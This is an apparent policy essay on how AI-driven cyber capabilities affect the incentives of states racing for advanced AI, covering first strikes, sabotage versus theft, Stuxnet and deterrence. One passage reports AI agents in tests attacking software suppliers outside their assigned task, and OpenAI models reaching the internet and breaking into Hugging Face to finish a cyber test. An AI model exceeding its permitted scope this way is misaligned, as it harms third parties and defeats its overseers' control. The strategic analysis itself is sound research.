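Before AI could search for them, such flaws lasted for years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They found that a flaw and the means to exploit it survived 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders discovered only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, 89 per cent of a stockpile would still be secret after two years. If AI raised the rate of discovery to half the stockpile each year, only 25 per cent would remain secret after two years.

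AI has begun to find software flaws in large numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Mozilla used it to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single release.

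Suppose a government holds access that would be worth 100 units in a war, and sees a 30 per cent chance of war in two years' time. It could instead use the access now to disrupt its rival's AI programme, for a gain of 15 units after allowing for retaliation. If the access has an 89 per cent chance of surviving the two years, holding it is worth about 27 units (0.3 × 0.89 × 100), so the government should wait. If that chance is 25 per cent, holding it is worth only 7.5 units, and the government does better by using it now.

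This pressure would fall most heavily on the state that is behind in the AI race. Its rival's better models would be shutting it out of the rival's networks while finding new ways into its own. However, a government can often replace access that it loses, so it has reason to use its access immediately only if it expects new access to be much harder to get.

### Threats that no one can demonstrate

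A government can display its missiles to make its threats more believable without making the missiles less useful. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue in "Thermonuclear Cyberwar" (2017) that cyber weapons are different, because a state that proved it could switch off its rival's radars would show the rival what to repair. The state therefore has to keep the capability secret, and the rival bargains as though it did not exist. Gartzke and Lindsay call a related difficulty the cyber commitment problem.

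Fearon's example of two parties dividing $100, with war costing each $20, shows how secrecy can prevent a settlement. Suppose one state's hidden access gives it a 95 per cent chance of winning, while its rival believes the odds are even. The first state expects $75 from fighting and will accept no less. The rival expects $30 and will concede at most $70, so they cannot agree. If the first state could prove its advantage without losing it, the rival would know that fighting was hopeless and would accept almost any terms. But the proof would let the rival close the access and restore even odds, so the first state can either settle for much less than it could win or use the access.

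The same secrecy makes promises to withdraw hard to trust. A state could offer to give up its access to a rival's networks in exchange for concessions, but the rival could not check that the state had left every network, or stop it from breaking in again later.

A Cold War case shows how easily disclosure can ruin a capability. In the 1980s, the United States had a secret programme, Canopy Wing, to find ways to disrupt Soviet military command. East German intelligence bought documents about it from an American soldier, giving the Soviet side a chance to correct the weaknesses the documents revealed.

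AI may ease part of this problem, because a government can publish test results to show that its models are good at breaking into networks, without revealing which flaws the models have found. The rival then learns that the threat is real but not which of its systems the government could disable, so it cannot tell how much to concede. It may also become more afraid of a first strike.

### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

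States constantly break into each other's networks in peacetime, often for defensive reasons. Ben Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) why the victims may still feel threatened. A state that wants the option of a cyber-attack in wartime must break in long beforehand, because finding a way in can take months. A state that only wants warning of attacks on itself may also break into a rival's network to see what the rival's hackers are doing. A cautious defender cannot tell these two kinds of intrusion apart, so it assumes the intruder is preparing an attack and responds with intrusions of its own.

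American policy since 2018 illustrates the dilemma. Under what the Pentagon calls persistent engagement, American forces try to disrupt hostile activity at its source without waiting for it to reach American networks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States regards this as defence, but a Chinese official who found American software on a government server would have little reason to see it that way.

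The best-documented case on the other side is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the American government says works for China. In February 2024 American security agencies, led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict with the United States, because the targets made little sense for ordinary spying and the hackers had tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment. China denies responsibility, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan,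 and that the Americans present took this as a warning.

Volt Typhoon supports Buchanan's account only in part. The agencies could work out what the hackers probably wanted, because a water company has few secrets worth stealing. It would be much harder to tell what an intruder in an AI company wanted, because a thief would copy the same files that a saboteur would corrupt. If the *Journal*'s report is right, China even used the discovery of the intrusions as a threat, which is not what one would expect from Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. It could do so because it had access to so many networks that the Americans could not be sure they had found every intrusion.

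Neither side attacked after China's access was discovered. China knew the Americans were looking for it from May 2023, when Microsoft first publicly described the Chinese hacking group, but did not use the access before they closed it. The American government got a court's permission to remove the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers. The prospect of losing access was not enough to make China use it in peacetime, but a government that expected war within weeks would have much more reason to do so.

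### Forces that depend on networks

Armed forces use networks to find targets, share orders and move supplies. In a 2019 article, Jacquelyn Schneider describes a "capability/vulnerability paradox" in which the networks that make a force more effective also give its enemy something to disable at the start of a war. The enemy has a reason to attack the networks early, and the force that depends on them has a reason to fight while they still work.

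Suppose one force has a strength of 100 with its networks and 40 without them, and faces an opponent with a strength of 70. It wins if it strikes first and loses if the opponent disables its networks first. A less networked force with a strength of 80 at best and 75 at worst would win either way, so neither side would need to strike first. Schneider's argument implies that adopting AI throughout an army could make a crisis more dangerous even if the army became stronger overall. The effect is smaller for a force that can keep fighting with maps, radios and written orders.

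*Red Kraken*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses an exercise held there to show what an attacker might gain. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played the American side in a crisis over Taiwan set in summer 2027. China was played by an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, which CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

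The AI agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It later attacked firms that supply logistics software to military contractors. In the third round it targeted undefended AI systems and corrupted the data planners used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that China could use such attacks to slow an American mobilisation while leaders in Washington tried to work out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking.

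A delay of a few days helps China most just before it moves against Taiwan, and little once American ships have sailed. An American commander who expected the delay would want the ships to leave early, and China might read their departure as a sign that the United States had decided to fight. The exercise does not show that China would act this way, since an agent that learns from past Chinese operations will tend to repeat them. The size of the disruption also depended partly on the exercise's rules for tokens.

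### The threat to nuclear command

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a state could face overwhelming pressure to strike first if it feared for its nuclear forces or thought a rival was close to being able to launch an unstoppable cyber-attack, even if its information was incomplete. He also doubts that hotlines and diplomatic channels would be fast enough if automated systems on both sides were reacting to each other.

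Fearon expects a cyber-attack on nuclear command to do only temporary damage, but that may not reassure a leader who does not know whether the damage has already begun. Gartzke and Lindsay consider nuclear command the most dangerous target for a hidden cyber capability. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows what the other can do. If one side has secretly broken into the other's command system, it may press its demands in a crisis because it expects to win, while the other stands firm because it believes its weapons still work.

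A government could also threaten nuclear command by accident. James Acton points out in "Escalation through Entanglement" (2018) that some early-warning satellites and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might disable one to protect its conventional missiles, and the victim might think a nuclear strike was coming. The United States said in its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command or warning systems.

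Brundage thinks Washington and Beijing would each generally prefer the other's nuclear command to be secure, though he can imagine a few cases in which one would want to break into the other's. A state that trusts its ability to retaliate after an attack has less need to strike first. But neither government can easily prove that it has left the other's systems alone, especially while its hackers are active in so many other networks.

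### What AI could do in tests by autumn 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month, finished the attack in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 solved about 71 per cent of a separate set of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview solved about 69 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

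In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. No model had completed the industrial control system attack before. AISI also found that the leading models were improving faster than its earlier estimate of the trend.

These simulations were easier than a real attack because no defenders tried to stop the intruder and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, consider tests with active defenders necessary because simpler tests are now too easy for AI. But tests with defenders cost more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. An intelligence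 agency would need to know how a model performs against a particular rival's defenders, which no published test measures.

A government that used AI agents against a rival might also start an attack that it had never ordered, and the rival would probably assume that the attack was deliberate. In AISI tests reported by The Next Web in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off, and all the targets were simulated. In July, however, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test reached the internet and broke into the real AI platform Hugging Face to complete their task, according to CSIS.

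Hackers already use AI heavily in their campaigns. Chinese hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to automate 80 to 90 per cent of one operation, according to Just Security, which calls it the first known large campaign planned and executed mainly by AI. Anthropic, which disclosed the operation in November 2025, said the hackers had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few.

China's own models seem to be some months behind. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. That range covers general ability, and the gap in cyber skills could be wider or narrower. After committee briefings on Mythos, Representative Michael McCaul said that China was "three to five months behind" and that this was not very long (Defense One,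 2026). His remark is evidence of what some American politicians believe about the gap, and that belief may influence their decisions more than the gap's true size. If he is right, the United States would have only a few months to repair its most important networks before China had a comparable tool.

### How players behaved

Simulation games offer some evidence of how people respond to such fears. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, run over four years, in which teams played governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. In "quite a few games", the team in second place attacked the leader. The facilitators found that a hidden build-up of cyber capability could be more destabilising than an open build-up of conventional military power, because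 rivals could not see how large it was. This agrees with Gartzke and Lindsay's reasoning about secret capabilities.

The lessons come from the organizers' experience of running the games, so they do not show what would have happened if the same players had faced a rival with weaker or more visible cyber forces. Players before 2024 also had far less experience with capable AI than officials have now.

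In RAND's more structured Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior American officials who must advise the president in an AI-related crisis, with someone acting as the National Security Advisor to lead the discussion. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios, one of which, "Cyber Surprise", concerns a cyber crisis. He says the exercises are meant to prepare for such events, not to predict them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario, "Two Moonshots". Participants who thought that the first country to reach advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. In the terms of the game above, they put a higher value on moving first. This fits Mueller's view that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts, though in six discussions it is hard to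 separate a person's beliefs about AI from a general preference for tough policies.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which officials faced similar choices (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). Fifteen to twenty senior officials in each country played cabinet members in an AI-related crisis. The lessons were about protecting important systems, working with allies and agreeing in advance on thresholds for escalation. None of these governments is a leading competitor in the AI race, so their officials had less to gain from striking first than American or Chinese officials might.

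### When better defence calms an attacker and when it hurries one

The AI that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the owner, who can then fix them, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Armed forces have started to test similar tools. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that, after an exercise with 14 industry executives, the US Army planned to buy some of the AI tools they had suggested and try them in two cyber defence units. This is a small start, because the country's ports, railways and airports belong largely to companies and local authorities.

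Strong defence on both sides makes waiting safer. Suppose a first strike is worth 0.95, but better backups and manual controls raise the value of being struck while waiting from 0 to 0.2. Striking first then becomes the better choice only when the chance of attack exceeds 33 per cent, rather than 14 per cent. If stronger networks also reduce the value of a first strike to 0.8, that threshold rises to 67 per cent. A government could then think an attack more likely than not and still prefer to wait.

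The danger of a first strike is greatest while the rival is still strengthening its defences. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, warns that AI may favour attackers until defenders have adopted it widely. An AI model can find a flaw much faster than a power company can update equipment that must run day and night. Updates can even help attackers for a while, because a skilled hacker or a capable model can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. A government that sees its rival beginning such repairs knows that it will soon lose its access to the rival's systems. If it expects war, it has a reason to attack before the repairs are finished; otherwise, losing access mainly sets back its spying.

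One-sided defence can also frighten a rival. If the leading state repaired its own networks but kept its access to its rival's, it could attack with less fear of a cyber-attack in return. A first strike worth only 0.8 to it because of the expected reprisal might now be worth 0.95. Its rival would notice and become more willing to strike early. Missile defence causes the same worry when it looks good enough to stop a weakened enemy's retaliation, even if the country that built it only wants protection.

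Repairs to widely used software are less one-sided. American and Chinese organisations both rely on open-source programs such as the Linux operating system, so a published fix protects networks in both countries and closes access that either government may have been saving for a war. A state that keeps a newly found flaw secret and protects only its own systems gains an advantage, but it also gives its rival more reason to fear a first strike.

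## What a cyber-attack on an AI programme could achieve

Sabotage would mainly gain an attacker time, because the rival would still know how to build AI. The gain depends on how long the rival takes to recover, how far ahead the rival was and what the attacker does in the meantime. The best-documented case of preventive cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

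### What Stuxnet gained

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes the origins of the cyber operation against Iran's Natanz plant, based on interviews with anonymous American, European and Israeli officials. In 2006 President George W. Bush feared that the plant would produce material for nuclear weapons. His advisers thought bombing it would inflame the region with uncertain results, and European allies were divided over sanctions. A cyber operation was a way to buy time, or "throw a little sand in the gears", as one participant put it. The Americans also wanted to persuade Israel not to bomb the plant, so they made the Israelis partners.

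*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) cites forensic evidence that the operation took five years to develop. The two countries first spent months mapping how the plant worked, then tested the worm on the same type of centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. The first attacks came in 2008. The worm changed the speed of some centrifuges until they broke, while the control room's displays showed normal operation. Iranian managers blamed faulty parts or their own engineers, and dismissed some staff.

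The best evidence of the damage comes from international inspectors' reports. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used them to show that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out poor manufacturing. The officials Sanger cited also put the loss at nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but they dated it to the summer of 2010, when 5,000 were running. Up to a tenth of these machines could fail in an ordinary year, so the worm may have broken slightly more centrifuges in a few months than would normally fail in a year.

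Estimates of how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. The Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government doubted it. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, judged that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considered the evidence of any impact inconclusive and thought that Iran may even have benefited. She wrote, in a passage quoted by Datamation, that Iran increased its weapons potential while the world believed its programme had suffered a setback.

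Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not cripple the programme, but it may have delayed it, since the stockpile might have grown faster without the worm. Albright and colleagues found that output rose even in the months when the centrifuges broke, though it stayed far below their theoretical capacity. The administration's estimate also deserves some suspicion, because the administration was assessing its own operation.

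Even a short delay to Iran's nuclear programme could have been useful to the United States. President Obama told aides that if the Stuxnet operation failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work. Iran accepted temporary limits on its programme in November 2013, and Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until 2025. Nobody can show how much Stuxnet contributed to either outcome, but the Americans had a plan for the time they hoped to gain. A state that is behind in an AI race would also need a plan for using the time gained by a cyber-attack.

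In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay used Stuxnet to argue that cyber capabilities slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones, because turning a software flaw into a weapon that damages machinery is so complicated. Many writers had expected cyber weapons to help weak states, because attacking seemed cheap, easy and anonymous. Lindsay also thought such operations most attractive when deterrence is working, meaning that a government fears the consequences of using open force. That describes relations between nuclear powers well. His first conclusion is less encouraging for the state that is behind in the AI race, which would be attacking a technically stronger opponent. AI may since have made building such weapons easier, but the state ahead would have the best AI for the purpose.

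### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer offers a general reason why cyber operations disappoint those who order them. A hacker, like a spy, has to work through the victim's systems without being noticed. This creates what Maschmeyer calls a trilemma between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one usually worsens the other two. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts, intensity is how many targets it harms and how badly, and control is the attacker's hold over the system and over what happens as a result.

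An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so it makes more mistakes and the victim is more likely to detect the attack. An attack that spreads to more systems gives more people a chance to notice it. An attacker that wants precise effects must prepare for longer and usually attack fewer targets. Stuxnet's makers accepted a very slow operation in return for intensity and control, but they lost some control when the worm escaped from Natanz in 2010 and spread around the world. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, was quick and destructive but almost uncontrolled. It caused about $10 billion in damage, much of it to companies in countries that Russia had no evident wish to attack.

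A state that feared an imminent breakthrough in AI would need to act quickly and do serious damage, while avoiding harm that might start a war. Maschmeyer (2022) argues that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. The state's preparations could also go out of date. Natanz used an old design of centrifuge, so what the attackers learned in one year still applied in the next. AI companies keep installing new chips and rewriting their software, so a data centre would be very different by the time of an attack that took five years to plan.

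Healey (2022) replied that the trilemma leaves out several important factors. Aanonsen (2025) summarises his case in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*: one operation can hit many systems, the effects of repeated operations can add up, and states have so far been unwilling to pursue higher-stakes goals. Past operations may have been mild because their goals were modest, and a government that expected to lose its independence might tolerate far more unintended damage. According to War on the Rocks, American cyber operations are slow mainly because the forces inherited an intelligence agency's patient habits, which a government could change.

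AI could also make reconnaissance faster, but it would not necessarily relax the trilemma. The AI agents that attacked suppliers outside their task in the British tests were fast but poorly controlled, so a government that relied on them would still be giving up control for speed.

### What the owner could rebuild

Natanz had to keep thousands of machines running for months to accumulate enough uranium, so broken machines meant lost output. If an attack halted the training of an AI model, a developer that saves the model every few hours and stores copies elsewhere would lose only a few hours of work, plus repair time. Other parts of an AI programme are harder to restore.

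| Part of the programme | What makes recovery faster | What makes it slower |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copies stored elsewhere | Doubt about whether the copies are sound |
| Research knowledge | Staff remember it, and other firms use similar methods | Lost records of past experiments |
| Software | The owner can reinstall it | Checking every system for a remaining intruder |
| Chips | Unused or less important capacity at other sites | Few factories and long waiting lists |
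| Power and cooling equipment | Spare parts and temporary generators | Large items that manufacturers build to order |

An attack that only erases or scrambles data delays an AI programme mostly because staff must spend time on repairs and checks. A longer delay requires physical damage to equipment, as at Natanz, and cyber operations of that kind take the longest to prepare.

Even the destruction of many chips would not delay a fast-growing programme for long if deliveries continued, because new chips would soon outnumber those lost. Suppose that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys half of it without affecting new deliveries. The country regains its original stock after about seven months. It reaches twice that stock four months late, and four times that stock only two months late. An attack on the chip factories would have a more lasting effect, but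 it would also hurt an attacker that depended on them.

The owner can also choose which work to cut. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers. If it loses a third of all its chips, it can keep its research at full strength by cutting the customers' share from 50 per cent of its original capacity to about 17. Its income would fall, but a government that considered the race vital could replace the lost money. The government could also take chips from less advanced companies and give them to the leading one.

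Competition between companies also makes a country's lead harder to erase. If a country's three best developers are seven, five and four months ahead of a foreign rival, an attack that delays the first by a year still leaves the country with the second company's five-month lead. To draw level, the rival must delay each company by at least the length of its lead. If each attack has an independent 40 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all three succeed is about 6 per cent. The chance would be higher if the companies shared suppliers or software, because one flaw could then expose them all. A country with a single national project would not have this protection.

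#### Outages and hidden damage

When an attack shuts down a data centre, the owner notices at once and can switch to another site, call in engineers and start looking for an intruder. Hidden damage can waste much more time, because the owner keeps building on corrupted work. If an attacker starts corrupting a 90-day training run on day 20 and the company discovers it on day 80, the company loses 60 days of computing, compared with seven for a week-long outage.

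Suspicion of sabotage adds to the damage from an attack. According to Sanger, when a few centrifuges failed at Natanz, managers would shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and they later posted people in the plant to report by radio because they no longer trusted their instruments. AI researchers who discovered that someone had altered their results would have to work out which of the past year's experiments they could still trust, and might repeat many that were sound.

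Hidden damage is less dependable than these examples suggest. AI developers test their models constantly, so they may soon notice any alteration large enough to matter. The attacker might not know whether its sabotage had worked. In Iran, the Americans could follow the results through intercepted messages and images from inspectors' cameras, but no inspectors watch AI companies. An attacker might overestimate the damage and relax while its rival pulled ahead, or underestimate it and attack again unnecessarily. A company might also put a corrupted model to work before finding the fault, which could endanger everyone.

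### Bombed data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in 2026 give some idea of how long recovery takes after physical damage. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two of the company's sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Amazon said that the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted their power supply, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). Analysts cited in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) saw the attacks as a sign of a new kind of war, in which AI plays a growing strategic role.

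Amazon divides the data centres in each region into separate zones, so that if one fails the others can take over. Iranian drone strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Further drone and missile strikes hit the company's sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On 30 April, two months after the first strikes, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

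Backup plans often assume that failures are independent, but an enemy can cause several at once. A cyber-attack might do this more easily than drones could if distant sites ran the same software.

The recovery time is a poorer guide, because a cyber-attack leaves buildings standing and the owner does not need to rebuild unless it breaks equipment. Amazon's engineers also had to work in a region at war, where new strikes could undo their repairs. An outage of several months at one group of sites does not necessarily stop research for as long. These data centres provided general computing services to customers in the region, and losing them did not stop American companies from training models elsewhere. Bombing that put buildings out of use for months had little effect on the AI race, so a cyber-attack on a few sites would probably have less.

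### The arithmetic of delay

An attack lets the attacker draw level only if it delays the rival by at least the length of the rival's lead. Suppose an attack has a 40 per cent chance of delaying the rival by six months and otherwise does nothing. The average delay is 2.4 months (0.4 × 6), but no single attack would cause a delay of that length. If the rival leads by four months, the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of moving two months ahead. One attack could not close a lead of seven months, which is close to the recent estimate for American models over Chinese ones.

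If the benefits of AI come gradually, each month of delay has some value, and the average delay is a fair guide to the value of an attack. In a winner-take-most race, reducing the rival's lead from seven months to one may achieve nothing, because the rival still arrives first. The probability that the delay exceeds the lead is then a better measure.

Repeated attacks could close a longer gap, but the first attack usually makes the second harder. As Maschmeyer notes in Lawfare, a victim who discovers the operation can close the access with fairly simple steps. Suppose the chance of success halves after each attack, from 40 per cent to 20 and then 10. Three attacks would then gain 4.2 months on average, and even an endless series would gain only 4.8. If the attacker could find equally good new access each time, three attacks would gain an average of 7.2 months, and each further attack would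 add 2.4.

The table shows the attacker's chance of catching up with or overtaking its rival if each successful attack delays the rival by another six months and the attacker's own programme continues undisturbed.

| | Rival leads by six months | Rival leads by nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One attack | 40% | 0% |
| Three attacks, with access harder to find each time | 57% | 12% |
| Three attacks, with equally good access each time | 78% | 35% |

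The delay would probably be shorter than the repair time, because researchers whose computers are down can still analyse old results and plan experiments, and they may work faster once the computers are back. If they recovered a third of the time lost in a six-month interruption, the average gain from one attack would fall from 2.4 months to 1.6. The victim might also put far more people and money into its programme, as Iraq did after the raid on Osirak.

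The attacker also loses the intelligence it was getting from its access. Suppose that spying on the rival would have kept the attacker from falling another three months behind over the next year. If an attack is certain to expose the spying, the attacker loses those three months and gains an average of 2.4 months. It would then end up further behind, on average, than if it had kept spying, even if the rival never retaliated.

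Each month of delay is worth more when progress is fast. If capability doubles every year, a six-month delay cuts the capability of a rival seven months ahead from 1.5 times the attacker's to 1.06 times. If it doubles every two months, the same delay cuts it from 11 times to 1.4 times. A government that expected AI to start improving itself would therefore see much more value in an attack, and would want it to succeed before the acceleration began. Shutting down chips also has a greater effect when AI does most of the research, because it stops the AI doing the research as well as the experiments.

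A state that catches up by attacking its rival may fall behind again. It may have been behind because it has fewer chips, and an attack does not give it more. If it progresses only two-thirds as fast as its rival, then a year after catching up it will again be four months behind, measured at the rival's pace. To benefit permanently, it must reach some decisive threshold within that year, obtain an agreement while the two are equal, or keep attacking.

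### Theft as the alternative

Stealing the rival's best model closes the whole gap between the two countries' current models, however large. If the rival leads by seven months and the theft has a 40 per cent chance of success, the average gain is 2.8 months, only slightly more than the 2.4 months from sabotage. But a successful theft brings the attacker level for the moment, whereas successful sabotage would still leave it a month behind. A careful thief may also keep its access and steal the next model.

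The gain from a single theft is temporary. After seven months, the thief would have had an equally good model of its own, so it would benefit only by using the stolen one before then to speed up its research or sell services. Stolen methods stay useful for longer than stolen weights because researchers can apply them to future models, but the methods are harder to use if the original developers have not written down everything they know.

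For a state that sees AI mainly as a source of economic growth, theft is clearly a better choice than sabotage. The state can use what it steals in its own factories and public services, while sabotage only slows its rival. Theft also fits the "fast follower" strategy that Mueller attributes to China. It works only while there is something to copy, so a state that is behind has an interest in its rival's success. States have also long treated spying as normal, which makes the risks of theft easier to accept.

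Theft is less helpful to a state that is short of chips. If both countries have the same model but the rival has five times as many chips, the rival can run five times as many copies to do research, and may soon be ahead again. Theft also does not slow the rival down, so a government that most feared the rival reaching a decisive advantage would have to consider sabotage, which does.

An attacker could also steal a model and then sabotage its rival. A state seven months behind that stole its rival's best model and then delayed the rival by six months would be up to six months ahead, provided it had the chips to continue development from the stolen model. By leaving sabotage until last, it would lose its access only after taking what it wanted. A company that discovered a theft would therefore have some reason to fear sabotage next.

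## Retaliation, attribution and escalation

An attacker that delays its rival's AI programme may still lose overall if the rival's retaliation does more harm than the delay is worth. Even without retaliation, the attacker uses up its access, shows defenders how its tools work, and may damage companies in friendly countries, as NotPetya did. Any further harm depends on whether the rival can establish who attacked it and what it is willing to do in return.

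A missile strike would have worse consequences for the attacker than a cyber-attack in almost every respect. It would be impossible to hide and would probably kill people on the rival's territory. Cyber operations tend to destroy less, and War on the Rocks points out that this makes both launching an attack and tolerating one seem less serious. Good defences are also a weaker deterrent against cyber-attacks because the attacks are cheap. Mueller notes, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a government has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

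### How large a punishment must be

In the hypothetical winner-take-most race described earlier, the trailing state gets 15 units if it waits and 50 after a successful attack. If the attack has a 40 per cent chance of success, it gains the state 14 units on average (0.4 × 35) before any punishment. To deter the attack, the rival must threaten a punishment with an average loss of more than 14 units. The trailing state will discount that threat by the chance that the rival never identifies it as the attacker, and again by the chance that the rival decides not to respond.

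| Chance that the victim identifies the attacker | Chance that it then retaliates | Punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | more than 16 units |
| 60% | 60% | more than 39 units |
| 30% | 30% | more than 156 units |

The first row resembles a missile strike, and the last row resembles a well-hidden cyber operation. In the last row, the punishment would have to be worse than losing the entire 100-unit gain from advanced AI, so the victim would have to threaten something outside the AI race and make the attacker believe the threat.

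### Why an answer in kind may fail

The most natural punishment for sabotaging an AI programme is to sabotage the attacker's own. Mueller, citing a 2025 commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, doubts that this would deter a state that is losing the race. Such a state might gladly give up its own weaker programme to damage its opponent's stronger one.

How much a trailing state gains from an exchange of cyber-attacks depends on the damage each side does. If it is seven months behind and delays its rival by six, an equal delay in retaliation puts it seven months behind again. Its position in the race is unchanged, but it has lost little, because it expected to lose anyway and now has six more months to negotiate, spy or prepare. If both sides do so much damage that they have to start again, the lead disappears, which leaves the attacker better off.

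A state that wants AI mainly for economic growth, however, would lose real income if it went six months without better AI. The threat of retaliation in kind therefore works best on governments that had little reason to attack in the first place.

The state ahead could also hit back harder than it was hit. If it lost 6 months and set the attacker back 12 in return, the attacker would end up 13 months behind instead of 7. That would worry a government that hoped to follow closely and copy the leader, but would matter little to one convinced that coming second means subjection.

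### Why harsher threats are harder to believe

Punishments outside the AI race could hurt any attacker. The victim could impose sanctions, disrupt the attacker's power supply or bomb the base where its hackers work. Each of these would also do the victim some harm and might provoke a further attack, so the attacker may doubt that the victim would retaliate in these ways.

A government can make a threat more believable by announcing exactly what will trigger it. But Mueller argues that a precise red line also shows the opponent how far it can safely go, and that leaders dislike giving up their freedom to choose. He adds that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. Nuclear threats can work without being very credible, because even a small chance of catastrophe is frightening. He thinks they do discourage large attacks on either country's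 AI infrastructure. Below some level of damage, though, nobody would expect a nuclear response, and even the victim may not know in advance where that level lies.

Escalation is harder to predict when the target is AI, because governments have no history of such attacks to go by. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) ask how escalatory it would be to attack a rival's AI infrastructure, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if armed forces relied on their work. They leave both questions open, but think the answer will depend on how much a country's military relies on its AI.

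Some threats are easier to believe because the victim would benefit from carrying them out. For example, a government that cut off chip sales to its attacker would both punish the attacker and slow its AI programme. The threat is a weaker deterrent if the government has already cut off the chips for other reasons, because the attacker then has less to lose.

### Working out who did it

To attribute an attack, investigators first compare the intruder's code, servers and working methods with those of earlier operations. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages, reports from spies and sometimes evidence from inside the attacker's own networks. Analysts then ask who had the skill and the motive. An attacker can fake any one of these clues, but faking all of them consistently is much harder.

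Governments have often taken months to name a culprit in public:

| Attack | Date | First formal American accusation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | North Korea, December 2014 | under 4 weeks |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | North Korea, December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Russia, February 2018 | nearly 8 months |
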